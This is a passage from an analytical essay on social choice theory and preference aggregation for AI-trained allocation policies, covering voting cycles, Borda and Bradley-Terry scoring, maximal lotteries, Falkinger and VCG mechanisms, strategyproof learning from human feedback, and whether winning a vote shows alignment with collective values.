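Each of the nine rules applies one formula to everybody, so none of them can take player 2's share and give it to the others. In the unequal games used to test the policy, the three tail players had equal endowments, so if they contribute the same amounts, any such rule gives them the same payout. These three players, a majority of the four voters, then all rank the rules by that payout, so the majority's preferences cannot form a cycle. The rule that pays tail players most is the Condorcet winner, however the head player ranks the rules.

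This argument assumes that people always vote for the rule that pays them more. The virtual players voted probabilistically, so their average votes could still form a cycle. Suppose that replacing rule D with rule E lowers each tail player's payoff a little and raises the head player's a lot. Each tail player votes for E with probability 0.41 and the head player almost certainly does, so E wins about 2.2 of the four votes. Replacing E with F has the same effects, so F also wins about 2.2 votes against E. But the tail players' two small losses add up, and under the virtual players' voting formula each of them votes for D over F with probability 0.67. D then wins about 2.02 votes even without the head player, completing the cycle. The shared interest therefore made a cycle unlikely but not impossible.

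The protection disappears when a policy can tell the players apart. The vote-trained policy takes each player's endowment as input, and in a group with endowments of (10, 5, 4, 3), the endowments identify every player. A neural network could in principle learn to favour the player with 5 coins.

Suppose everyone in that group contributes everything and the policy gives the four players 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the fund. Three of them would gain if it gave 20, 30, 40 and 10 per cent instead. Three would also gain from each of the next two changes, first to 30, 40, 10 and 20 and then to 40, 10, 20 and 30. A fourth 3–1 vote would restore the original shares. In the real game, a player who got a poor share might stop contributing, which would make some of these changes less attractive but would not necessarily break the cycle.

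Equal endowments wouldn't always rule out cycles either. Tail players who contribute different amounts can want different rules, and a policy that remembers past rounds could single out a player by their record. Most real authorities could also single people out, because they know whom they pay. If cycles exist, a policy that trains against copies of itself, as in *HCMD-zero*, could keep beating its predecessors without becoming more popular overall.

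### Votes, elections and the lottery

"Winning the vote" can mean getting the largest share of votes or winning the most groups. Suppose a policy wins 4–0 in 40 per cent of groups and loses 1–3 in the other 60 per cent. It gets an average of 2.2 of the 4 votes per group, or 55 per cent of all votes, but loses the majority vote in most groups.

Koster and colleagues describe their aim as designing policies that people would vote to implement in a majoritarian election, but they trained their policy to maximise the expected number of votes. That objective exactly matches the lottery weighted by vote share that settled each vote in the experiment, but not a majority election. In the example, the lottery would select the policy for the final rounds with certainty in 40 per cent of groups and with a chance of one quarter in the rest, or 55 per cent overall.

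Training a policy to win elections could produce a different policy. The two policies compared earlier both win 2.5 votes on average. If players vote independently and a coin toss settles ties, the policy that has a 0.8 chance of winning each tail player's vote and a 0.1 chance of winning the head player's vote wins 73 per cent of elections, while the one with the same chance of winning every vote wins 68 per cent. Training to win elections would thus push a policy more strongly towards giving up the head player's vote, at least until he stopped contributing.

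The published results count votes rather than groups won. The policy received 53.8 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. It could have done so by winning most groups narrowly, or by losing most groups narrowly and winning the rest by a large margin. Counting the votes within each group in the public data would show which of these happened.

### One score for many people

Researchers who learn from comparisons often use an aggregation rule without deliberately choosing one. They pool everyone's answers and fit a single score to each option with the Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the options by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that a person prefers the option to another one.

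The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model that can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate, averaged over all the options, must equal its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising that option's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of options, so the scores and the actual average win rates rank the options in the same order.

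Fitting the model to the five people's rankings gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches the average win rates in the data, 60 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. But because it gives each a single score, it can only match these rates by scoring B above A, even though a majority prefers A to B.

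The outcome also depends on which options the researchers include. Including C helps B win because everyone prefers B to C, and adding more options like C would help B further. The survey warns that language models generate many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the scores in this way. A designer who compares many versions of a trained policy faces the same risk.

Respondents in the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues judged every pair of patients, so the fitted ranking had to order patients by the share of comparisons each one won.

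The vote-trained policy, by contrast, uses a voting formula that scores each player's own payout separately, so it doesn't merge the head player and the tail players into one imaginary person. Its objective also isn't a Borda count, because it is trained against a single rival. It would be one if the rival were drawn at random from a fixed set of policies, because the expected vote share would then be the average win rate. Koster and colleagues did choose the rival by average win rate, and the rule they chose also beat each of the others, so Borda and Condorcet agreed in this case.

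### What comparisons cannot show

Neither method accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares most users a small inconvenience but does much greater harm to the few who could use the grant.

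Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Average utility rises by 1.2 units. If the 20 per cent gained only 1 unit, average utility would fall by 0.6. In both cases 80 per cent of users would be against mentioning the grant, so the comparisons would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, even with unlimited data.

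They also show that if people's disagreements about every option follow the same random pattern, then under mild conditions the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Allocation policies are unlikely to meet that requirement. A head player and a tail player may disagree greatly about strict egalitarian division, but they have little to disagree about under a policy that leaves both close to their endowments.

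Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 may therefore achieve only half the highest possible average utility. In their model, each person's utility for an option lies between 0 and 1, and each person compares options according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which an option's score is β times its utility.

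The number β sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. When β is high, people choose the better option almost every time, whether it is much better or only slightly better, so their answers carry less information about strength of feeling. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With β = 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best average utility. For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than β².

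When the new model must also stay close to a reference model, as is usual for language models, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. It can be unbounded for a given β if researchers don't choose the two options in a pair independently.

These are worst cases over all possible populations, and typical losses could be far smaller. The allocation game also records each player's coins, which gives the designer more information than comparisons alone. Coins are an imperfect measure of utility, but the designer can use them to tell a loss of 1 from a loss of 10.

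### Breaking a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, then x gets more points than y. But this guarantee can fail when the model can't set each option's score independently. In practice it can't, because it has to score options that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from the options' features.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and tests it against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank x above y whenever every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. Fitting the model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar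 losses, violates both axioms for some sets of voters.

The proof uses two features and two blocs of voters. As an illustration, suppose the blocs are tail players and a head player, and the features are the tail players' share of the fund and the fund's size. Tail players want both to be larger but care much more about size. The head player wants the tail players' share to be smaller and doesn't care about size. If two policies are nearly identical, but one gives tail players a slightly smaller share of a slightly larger fund, everyone prefers that one. The head player prefers it because the tail players' share is smaller, and the tail players prefer it because the fund is larger.

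The fitted model has to use one pair of weights for everybody. These weights are set mainly to fit other policies that differ far more, and the majority's preferences on those policies make the weight on the tail players' share positive. If the weight on size is too small to offset this, the model ranks the unanimous favourite second. Getting that tiny difference wrong barely worsens the overall fit.

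Replacing individual answers with the majority's answer for each pair doesn't solve the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that many developers do this before they fit the scores. When each option can have its own score, the result is the Copeland ranking, which orders options by how many others they beat by majority. In the weighted-sum model, Ge and colleagues show that fitting to majority answers restores majority consistency. But any rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate Pareto optimality, because it treats a 51 per cent majority and a unanimous one identically.

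Their own rule fills the collective ranking from the top. It considers only the options that some set of weights can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills each later place in the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms and runs in reasonable time. A later method, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), turns majority preferences into constraints on the weights. It drops some constraints to break cycles, but never one that comes from a unanimous preference. Its solutions satisfy both axioms and also put a Condorcet winner first.

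Ge and colleagues prove that violations can occur but do not estimate how often they do. A designer who scores allocation policies by a few summary features, such as surplus and the Gini coefficient, could check for violations by looking for pairs of policies that everyone ranked the same way but the model ranked differently.

### Four criteria, one set of payoffs

A designer who knows what each person would get under each policy can choose a policy without relying on rankings. The table shows how many coins each of three people would get under three policies, with numbers chosen so that the criteria lead to different choices. For now, we treat coins as utility.

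| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | **8** | 512 |
| Y | 12 | 12 | 4 | 28 | 4 | **576** |
| Z | 20 | 2 | 7 | **29** | 2 | 280 |

Adding up utilities selects policy Z, giving priority to the worst-off person selects X, and multiplying utilities selects Y. Majority voting selects no winner, because Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, each by 2–1. The Borda count also produces a tie, with 3 points for each policy.

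The **sum of utilities** selects Z even though person 2 gets only 2 coins, because person 1's gain is larger than the others' losses. It requires a common unit, so that a coin's worth of benefit counts the same for everyone. The policy for the shared resource that can run out had this kind of objective, with coins as the unit. The choice can change if coins matter less to people who have many. If every doubling of a person's coins adds the same amount of utility, then utility is logarithmic in coins, and the sum selects Y because adding the logarithms ranks the policies in the same order as multiplying everyone's coins.

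**Worst-off first.** This criterion, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, compares policies by the smallest amount anyone gets. It selects X, and would even if Y gave persons 1 and 2 a thousand coins each. In the allocation game, it also does little to discourage free riding. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), suppose the head player and one tail player keep everything while the other two tail players give everything. The fund is 12.8 coins. A policy that follows this criterion gives 1.6 coins to the tail player who kept 4, and 5.6 to each contributor, so all three end with 5.6. The tail player who kept his coins would have had 6.4 by contributing them, which gives him some incentive to do so, but the contributors might object that he ended up with as much as they did.

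Ranking options by the product of people's utilities favours balanced gains without requiring equality. It also needs no common unit, since doubling all of person 1's numbers doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But the designer must choose a zero point. If the three people start with 6, 1 and 3 coins and the designer multiplies their gains instead of their totals, X scores 70, Y 66 and Z 56, so X wins.

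An advantage of multiplying players' gains in the allocation game is that it gives weight to keeping the head player in. Among selfish players with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the liberal egalitarian rule leaves the head player with no gain, so its product is 0. The libertarian rule scores about 83. The AI Economist's objective, equality times productivity, tied these two rules. The rule with w = 0.65, which spreads the gains more evenly, scores about 115. The drawback is that a zero gain for any one player makes the whole product zero, so a head player who refuses to contribute could make an otherwise good policy score 0.

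**Maximal lotteries.** A lottery can settle a cycle that no single policy wins. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery chooses each policy x with a probability p(x) such that, for every rival y,

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0$$

On average, no rival would then get more votes than the policy drawn. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes them as the solution to a game in which two players each pick an option and the margin between the options is the payoff. Such a solution always exists, and a computer can find it efficiently.

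For X, Y and Z, the maximal lottery gives each policy a one-third chance, as in rock, paper, scissors. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always chooses that option. For example, if one of two referees gets 55 per cent of the votes in a large population, a maximal lottery would always choose that referee, while the lottery in the 2022 experiment would do so with a 55 per cent chance.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the method for language models, which already produce varied answers to the same prompt. Gölz and colleagues also support it, showing that maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion the lower bound allows. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on the same game, keeps that guarantee when the new model has to stay close to a reference model. Unlike with the Borda count, adding near-copies of an option doesn't skew the result.

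An allocation policy is a harder case, because people have to live on the result. Person 2 would get 8 coins if the lottery drew X, 12 if it drew Y and 2 if it drew Z. On average, person 2 would get 7.3 coins and person 3 would get 6.3, so if they care about their average, both would rather have X for certain. The lottery's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers votes between the drawn policy and a rival, not votes on the lottery itself.

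The timing of the draw matters too. If the designer draws one policy and keeps it, some groups are stuck with an outcome that a majority would vote to replace. If the designer draws again every round, players must choose their contributions before they know how the fund will be divided. They will respond to the average of the policies, and may contribute amounts they would not have contributed under any single policy. The payoffs and votes that determined the lottery would then no longer apply.

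## When people act strategically

People who understand an aggregation rule may misreport their preferences, and the rule can only combine what they report. They may also change how they play. For example, a head player may stop paying into a liberal egalitarian fund because it loses him money, or he may stop in order to influence the next policy, which researchers will train on his choices. Economists have a simple remedy for players who adapt to the current policy, but players who try to distort the training data are much harder to deal with.

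### Making it pay to contribute

In 1996 the economist Josef Falkinger proposed rewarding people who contribute more than the others' average and fining people who contribute less. In the allocation game, each player would get an equal share of the fund plus β times the gap:

$$y_i = \frac{rC}{4} + \beta\,(c_i - c_{-i})$$

As before, $c_{-i}$ is the average contribution of the other three players. The rewards and fines cancel out whatever people do, so the designer never needs outside money. One more coin from a player raises that player's reward by β. It also adds a third of a coin to the average that each of the other three has to match, which costs each of them β/3.

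A player who contributes one more coin gets back 0.4 from the equal share and β from the reward, so contributing is profitable once β exceeds 0.6. These rules are the v = 0 members of the (w, v) family, with β = r(w − ¼), so the threshold corresponds to w = 0.625. The table gives the w for each β and the returns when players with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4) all contribute everything.

| β | w | What an extra coin brings its owner | Head player's return | Each tail player's return |
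|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict egalitarian) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.15 | 13.3 | 7.3 |
| 1.20 (libertarian) | 1 | 1.60 | 16.0 | 6.4 |

An allocation policy cannot raise β above 1.2, because at higher values a player who gave nothing would owe more in fines than an equal share of the fund, and the policy can hand out coins but not collect them.

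The row for 0.75 sets β = 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of players. An extra coin then gains its owner (r − 1)/k, which is positive whenever the fund grows. A designer who knew only the number of players could therefore set β so that selfish players contribute exactly when contributing helps the group. This works here because a coin is worth the same to everyone. *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004) points out that in games with linear payoffs like this one, the designer generally has to know the players' preferences.

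Falkinger's rule can fine poor players even when they contribute everything they have. With endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), if everyone contributes fully, a player with 4 coins is fined because the other three contribute 6 on average. At β = 0.64, the fine is about 1.3 coins a round. The vote-trained policy avoids this by counting contributions as fractions of endowments, although its threshold leads it to penalize partial contributions more harshly than Falkinger's rule does.

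### Whether people respond as predicted

In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (2000), Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter ran a large series of experiments comparing play with and without their mechanism. They report immediate and large efficiency gains in many different settings. They also report that the Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour rather well, which is unusual for public goods games because people normally contribute more than selfish players would.

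In one version, each player in a group of four had 50 points. Each additional point a player kept was worth less than the last, so the group did best if everyone gave 40 points rather than all 50. Theory predicts that each player gives 10 points without the rule and 30 with it when β = 2/3.

Bracht and colleagues ran a similar game with 84 people in pairs. A pair did best when its contributions totalled 40. Each pair played 20 rounds without a mechanism and then 20 rounds with one. Some pairs played under Falkinger's rule, with β at 1/3 or 9/19. In the other pairs, each player could offer to subsidise the partner's contributions before the two decided how much to contribute.

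| Rounds | Predicted total | Average total, first five rounds | Average total, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, then β = 1/3 | 20, then 30 | 35.5, then 38.4 | 25.1, then 29.0 |
| No mechanism, then β = 9/19 | 20, then 38 | 36.5, then 52.2 | 23.0, then 39.0 |
| No mechanism, then subsidies | 20, then 40 | 35.7, then 37.1 | 24.4, then 31.7 |

The larger β clearly worked. Pairs at first gave more than was good for them, then settled close to the prediction. The evidence for the smaller β is weaker than the jump from 25 to 38 points suggests. Contributions had also started high in the rounds without a mechanism, so most of the jump could come from starting a new game. The gain is about 4 points when comparing only the last five rounds of each part, which is still statistically significant.

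Subsidies should have produced the highest total but fell well short of it, and participants found them harder to understand. This matters for the allocation game too. Bracht and colleagues explained the formula, gave players a table of incomes and checked that they understood it, whereas Koster and colleagues' players had to work out each policy from its payouts. They might therefore have approached the equilibrium of Falkinger's rule more slowly.

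### Asking people what a project is worth

In the allocation game, the designer knows what each coin is worth to its owner, so Falkinger's rule works without asking people what they want. Suppose instead that four people must decide whether to build something that costs 40 coins, at 10 coins each, and only they know how much they would value it. If the designer adds up the values they report, anyone in favour can claim a huge benefit and anyone against can claim a huge loss.

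The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes truthful reporting each person's best strategy by charging people for the effect of their report on everyone else. The second-price auction is its simplest case. For a public project, the designer builds the project if the reported net values add up to more than zero. A person whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the others' combined loss from the change.

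| Person | Value of project | Net value after paying 10 | Total net value to the others | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 12 | −7 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | −3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

The net values add up to 5, so the designer builds the project. Without person 1, the others would have rejected it, because it leaves them 7 coins worse off in total. Person 1 therefore pays 7 coins and still gains 5 overall.

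Lying doesn't help any of them. Person 1 could report a net value of 9 instead of 12, but the tax would still be 7, because it depends only on the others' reports. If person 1 reported 6, the project would stop and person 1 would lose the gain of 5. Person 4 could block the project by reporting −11, but would then pay a tax of 10 to avoid a loss of 5.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $v_i$ be person i's true net value, $S_{-i}$ the sum of the others' reports, and d equal 1 if the designer builds and 0 if not. Person i ends up with

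$$u_i = d\,(v_i + S_{-i}) - \max(0,\,S_{-i})$$

Person i cannot affect the last term. The first term is largest if the designer builds exactly when $v_i + S_{-i}$ is positive, and reporting honestly ensures that.

The guarantee covers only a person who lies alone. If persons 3 and 4 both report −20, the project fails and they avoid losses of 3 and 5 coins. Neither pays any tax, because each one's report is enough to stop the project without the other's. In the allocation game, three tail players with the same interests would be natural partners for this kind of agreement.

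### Where the tax goes

The designer has to do something with the 7 coins person 1 pays in tax. Sharing them equally among the other three people gives each 2.33, but it also gives person 4 a reason to lie. If person 4 reports −8 instead of −5, the project still goes ahead, person 1's tax rises to 10, and person 4's share of it rises to 3.33.

No other refund rule solves this in general. In the 1970s the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if a mechanism always makes the efficient decision and honesty is always a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, it must pay each person an amount h that depends only on the others' reports and may be negative. If the project goes ahead, each person must also receive the sum of the others' reported net values.

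With two people, the impossibility takes only a few lines. The payments that depend on the decision add up to $v_1 + v_2$ if the designer builds and to 0 otherwise. For the budget to balance, the other payments have to cancel them:

$$\max(0,\,v_1+v_2) = -h_1(v_2) - h_2(v_1)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of a term that depends on $v_1$ and a term that depends on $v_2$. Suppose each value can be 1 or −1. Then the right-hand side has the same total over (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as over (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because each total uses each value of $v_1$ and each value of $v_2$ once. But the left-hand side totals 2 over the first two pairs and 0 over the other two, so no choice of h can balance the budget in all four cases.

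Tacchetti and colleagues attribute the loss of budget balance to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about choosing from people's rankings without using money. They also describe neural networks that learn to return as much of the money as possible while keeping honesty each person's best strategy. The money they can't return would still be a problem in the allocation game, where the policy has to pay out the whole fund.

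Falkinger's rule balances its budget without contradicting the theorem because it isn't designed to make honesty dominant for every possible set of private values. It may also suit real people better. Bracht and colleagues note that earlier experiments with Groves–Clarke mechanisms, the family this tax belongs to, had disappointing results.

### Voting without money

Designers often can't charge people for their opinions and have to rely on votes. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that dictatorships, which always select one particular voter's favourite, are the only strategyproof rules when at least three options can win, voters may rank the options in any order, and the rule always selects a single winner without using chance.

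The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, but it concerns lying instead of consistency. In the earlier example with five voters, policy B beat A by 7 points to 6 under the Borda count, and A's three supporters all ranked B second. If one of them lies and ranks B last, B drops to 6 points and ties with A. If two do so, A wins.

With only two options, the theorem doesn't apply, and an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Koster and colleagues' lottery gives people a stronger reason to be honest. A single ballot often doesn't change the result of a majority vote, so lying often does the voter no harm, but in the lottery each vote adds a quarter to its policy's probability of winning. A player who values the last four rounds at $u_A$ under policy A and $u_B$ under policy B therefore gains $(u_A - u_B)/4$ on average by voting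 for A instead of B, however the others vote.

The lottery amounts to drawing one of the four ballots at random and choosing the option marked on it. This method remains strategyproof with any number of options if each ballot lists one favourite, but it may miss a good compromise. Suppose each of four people has a different favourite, worth 10 to that person and nothing to the others, while a fifth option is worth 9 to everyone. Drawing a ballot gives each person 2.5 on average and never selects the fifth option.

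### Playing for the next policy

The argument for honest voting in the lottery is based only on the four rounds that follow the vote. Koster and colleagues added new human games to the data for their virtual players and trained again, so what people did could also affect later policies. A player who expected to be subject to those policies would also have to weigh that effect.

A misleading vote could cost the voter little. In the earlier example of voting on principle, a vote for the lower-paying policy cost only 2 coins on average. Such a vote is worth casting if it shifts the next policy enough to earn the voter more than 2 extra coins later. The risk is most direct in *HCMD-zero*, which fitted its voting model to people's votes in every cycle. Koster and colleagues used a fixed voting formula, which left less room for strategic voting, although they had based the formula on votes in their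 pilot games.

Misleading play usually costs more. Suppose a head player under the libertarian rule wants future policies to treat head players more generously. He could refuse to contribute for a whole game, to teach the virtual players that head players contribute only when they get a very good deal. The virtual players only imitate behaviour, so they would learn the same thing from his refusal as from a sincere one. A policy trained on them might then offer head players more to keep them contributing. But refusing loses him 6 coins a round, or 60 over the game. If the next policy pays him 1 extra coin a round, he needs 60 rounds to recover the loss.

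In the published experiments, players had little reason to try to manipulate the policy. Each group supplied only a tiny fraction of the thousands of blocks of data, the researchers recruited new people for the next stage, and players did not know that one of the referees was a neural network. Even if many head players wanted to mislead the training, each would bear the full loss from refusing to contribute, while all head players would share the benefit. Manipulating the policy would therefore itself be a public goods game, in which head players could free ride on others' refusals to contribute.

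These protections would weaken if an organisation used the method on its own members. Suppose a company with 40 employees retrains its bonus policy every year on how those employees work and vote. The policy would then affect the same people who supply its data, each of them would have a noticeable influence on it, and they could easily agree on a plan. Surveys about hypothetical allocations are even easier to distort, because people give up nothing by answering falsely. For example, a volunteer driver who helps to train an algorithm for food deliveries can exaggerate a dislike of long trips without making any trips.

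### What a strategyproof learner gives up

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a learning algorithm can remove the incentive to lie. In their model, k people each compare pairs of outcomes, and the algorithm uses their answers to choose a policy. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. A person can lie by answering as if their weights were different. The designer wants to maximise average utility.

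One of their examples can be restated in terms of allocations. Suppose policy A pays a head player and a tail player 2 coins each, while policy B pays the head player 3 and the tail player nothing. Each cares only about their own payout. If both answer honestly, the totals are 4 for A and 3 for B, so an algorithm that adds up utilities selects A. But the head player can answer as if he disliked the tail player's payout as much as he likes his own. Policy A then appears to be worth 0 to him and 2 to the tail player, for a total of 2, while B still totals 3. The algorithm selects B, and the head player gets 3 coins instead of 2.

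Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are vulnerable to this kind of lie. One maximises average utility and the other maximises the utility of the worst-off person. For the method based on average utility, they prove that a single liar can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. The liar exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, and the algorithm then produces a policy that satisfies this preference but loses nearly everything of value.

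The researchers prove that any strategyproof algorithm, meaning one that removes every incentive to lie, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of people. With four people, that is a quarter. More data cannot raise this limit, because the proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, the algorithm must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be worthless to everybody.

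The limit also applies to random mixtures of such rules. In the example with four favourites and a compromise, if the value of the compromise rises from 9 to almost 10, drawing a ballot at random achieves barely more than a quarter of the best average.

### Taking the median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and restrict the kinds of problem their algorithm has to solve. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

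1. Estimate each person's weights from that person's comparisons, choosing the weights that make the answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the person reported.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across people, for every combination of weights those regions allow.
4. Calculate each policy's value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy for which that value is highest.

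A median is useful because people can't move it closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose the four players in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group choose β for Falkinger's rule. Selfish tail players want the lowest β that reliably keeps everyone contributing, say 0.64, and the head player wants 1.2. If the designer averages their requests, honest requests give 0.78, but the head player can raise the result to 1.2 by asking for 2.88. If the designer instead uses the lower of the two middle requests, the result is 0.64 whatever the head player asks for.

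This works because each player has an ideal β and likes other values less the further they are from it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences at all, so it doesn't rule out a strategyproof rule here.

With several features, the median needs a stronger condition. The researchers assume that the average outcomes available to the designer form a box, meaning the designer can set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so people can't gain on one feature by lying about another.

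Allocation problems violate this condition. If the features are the players' shares, they must add up to one, so the designer can't raise one share without lowering another. In the example with the head player and the tail player, the head player gained by lying about the tail player's payout because no available policy paid him 3 coins and her 2. A box would have included that policy and removed the conflict. The features could instead be the fund's size and the Gini coefficient, but a policy that improves one often worsens the other. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to dividing a fund among several people.

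Where the condition does hold, the most a person can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Quadrupling n halves the bound. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when person i's comparisons give good information about every policy the algorithm might choose. Learning algorithms usually need good information only about the best policy, but here a lie might lead the algorithm to choose any of the others.

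The loss in average utility has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding people shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

The first part also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more people take part, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. If 80 per cent of people give a feature a weight of −1 and 20 per cent give it +10, the median is −1 and the average is +1.2, however many people the designer asks. Using the median stops the minority from swaying the result by exaggerating, but it also stops them from swaying it when their stake really is that large.

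Kleine Buening and colleagues mention two other approaches. One is to pay people according to VCG-like rules, which they consider impractical in many real settings. The other, which Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed in 2024, is to learn over time who gives the most accurate feedback and give that person more weight. This makes sense when the question has a right answer, but a head player and a tail player who want different shares can both report their preferences accurately.

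The argument for the median algorithm is mathematical, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not test it on people dividing money. Their model also gives each person a fixed list of comparisons, so people can falsify their answers but cannot affect which comparisons they get. Players in the allocation game have more ways to act strategically, because their contributions help determine the size of the fund, the payouts everyone sees and how the others play in the next round.

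## What winning a vote justifies

Suppose that everybody votes honestly and nobody tries to steer the training. A policy that wins may then seem to have earned the right to govern. But a vote count supports the conclusion that a policy is aligned with collective values only if four premises hold:

1. The votes show what these players prefer.
2. These players stand for the people whom the policy would govern.
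3. What most people prefer may bind the rest.
4. A policy that wins in the game will also win, and work, outside it.

Koster and colleagues don't make the argument in this form, and they reject one conclusion readers might draw from it. But they do present their result as a proof of concept for "value-aligned policy innovation".

### What the votes show

The first premise is the safest. Players had lived under both policies, their choice affected their pay, and they had no reason to misstate it. But they could only compare two options, so a player who disliked both could not say so. The policy's lead also depended on its rival, and was much larger against strict egalitarian division than against the liberal egalitarian rule. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues count the choice of rivals among the ways in which people keep control of the process. Choosing the rivals does give people control,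 but it also lets whoever chooses them influence how popular a policy looks.

Players mostly voted for whichever policy paid them better, so a win suggests that most of them did better under the winning policy than under the one alternative offered. That is a preference, but calling it a collective value overstates what the vote shows.

### Whether the players stand for anyone else

Koster and colleagues recruited players over about eight months through two crowdsourcing platforms and paid them up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. They recorded no personal information. This protected the players' privacy, but it means nobody can check whether rich and poor people voted differently, and nobody can reweight the votes to match a population.

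Reweighting votes to match the population can change which policy wins. Suppose a policy wins 70 per cent of the votes of people who think wealth is mostly luck, and 40 per cent of the votes of people who think the wealthy earned it. If 80 per cent of the sample think wealth is mostly luck, the policy gets 64 per cent of the vote. In a population where only 30 per cent think so, it would get 49 per cent. Recruiting more players from the same platforms would make the 64 per cent estimate more precise but would not correct the imbalance in the sample.

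Beliefs about luck matter here because the game assigns endowments at random. *Fairness Across the World* (2026), by Ingvild Almås and colleagues, reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided, as a third party, whether to redistribute money between two people who had done a task (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). The source of an inequality affected these decisions far more than the cost of redistribution did. Countries differed mainly in whether people considered inequality caused by luck fair. The meritocratic view, which accepts inequality from merit but not from luck, was most common in the West, but libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries.

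Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden put Americans and Norwegians in identical situations and found that both accepted far more inequality when it came from merit instead of luck. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer countries are more meritocratic, and so are richer people within a country.

The head player gets the 10 coins purely by luck, so the game probably shows redistribution at its most acceptable. If head players had earned their coins, others might think they deserved to keep more. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) surveyed 506 people in the UK and Germany for *Ruled by robots*. When one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and another had earned none, 76 per cent of respondents left the tokens where they were and 22 per cent split them equally.

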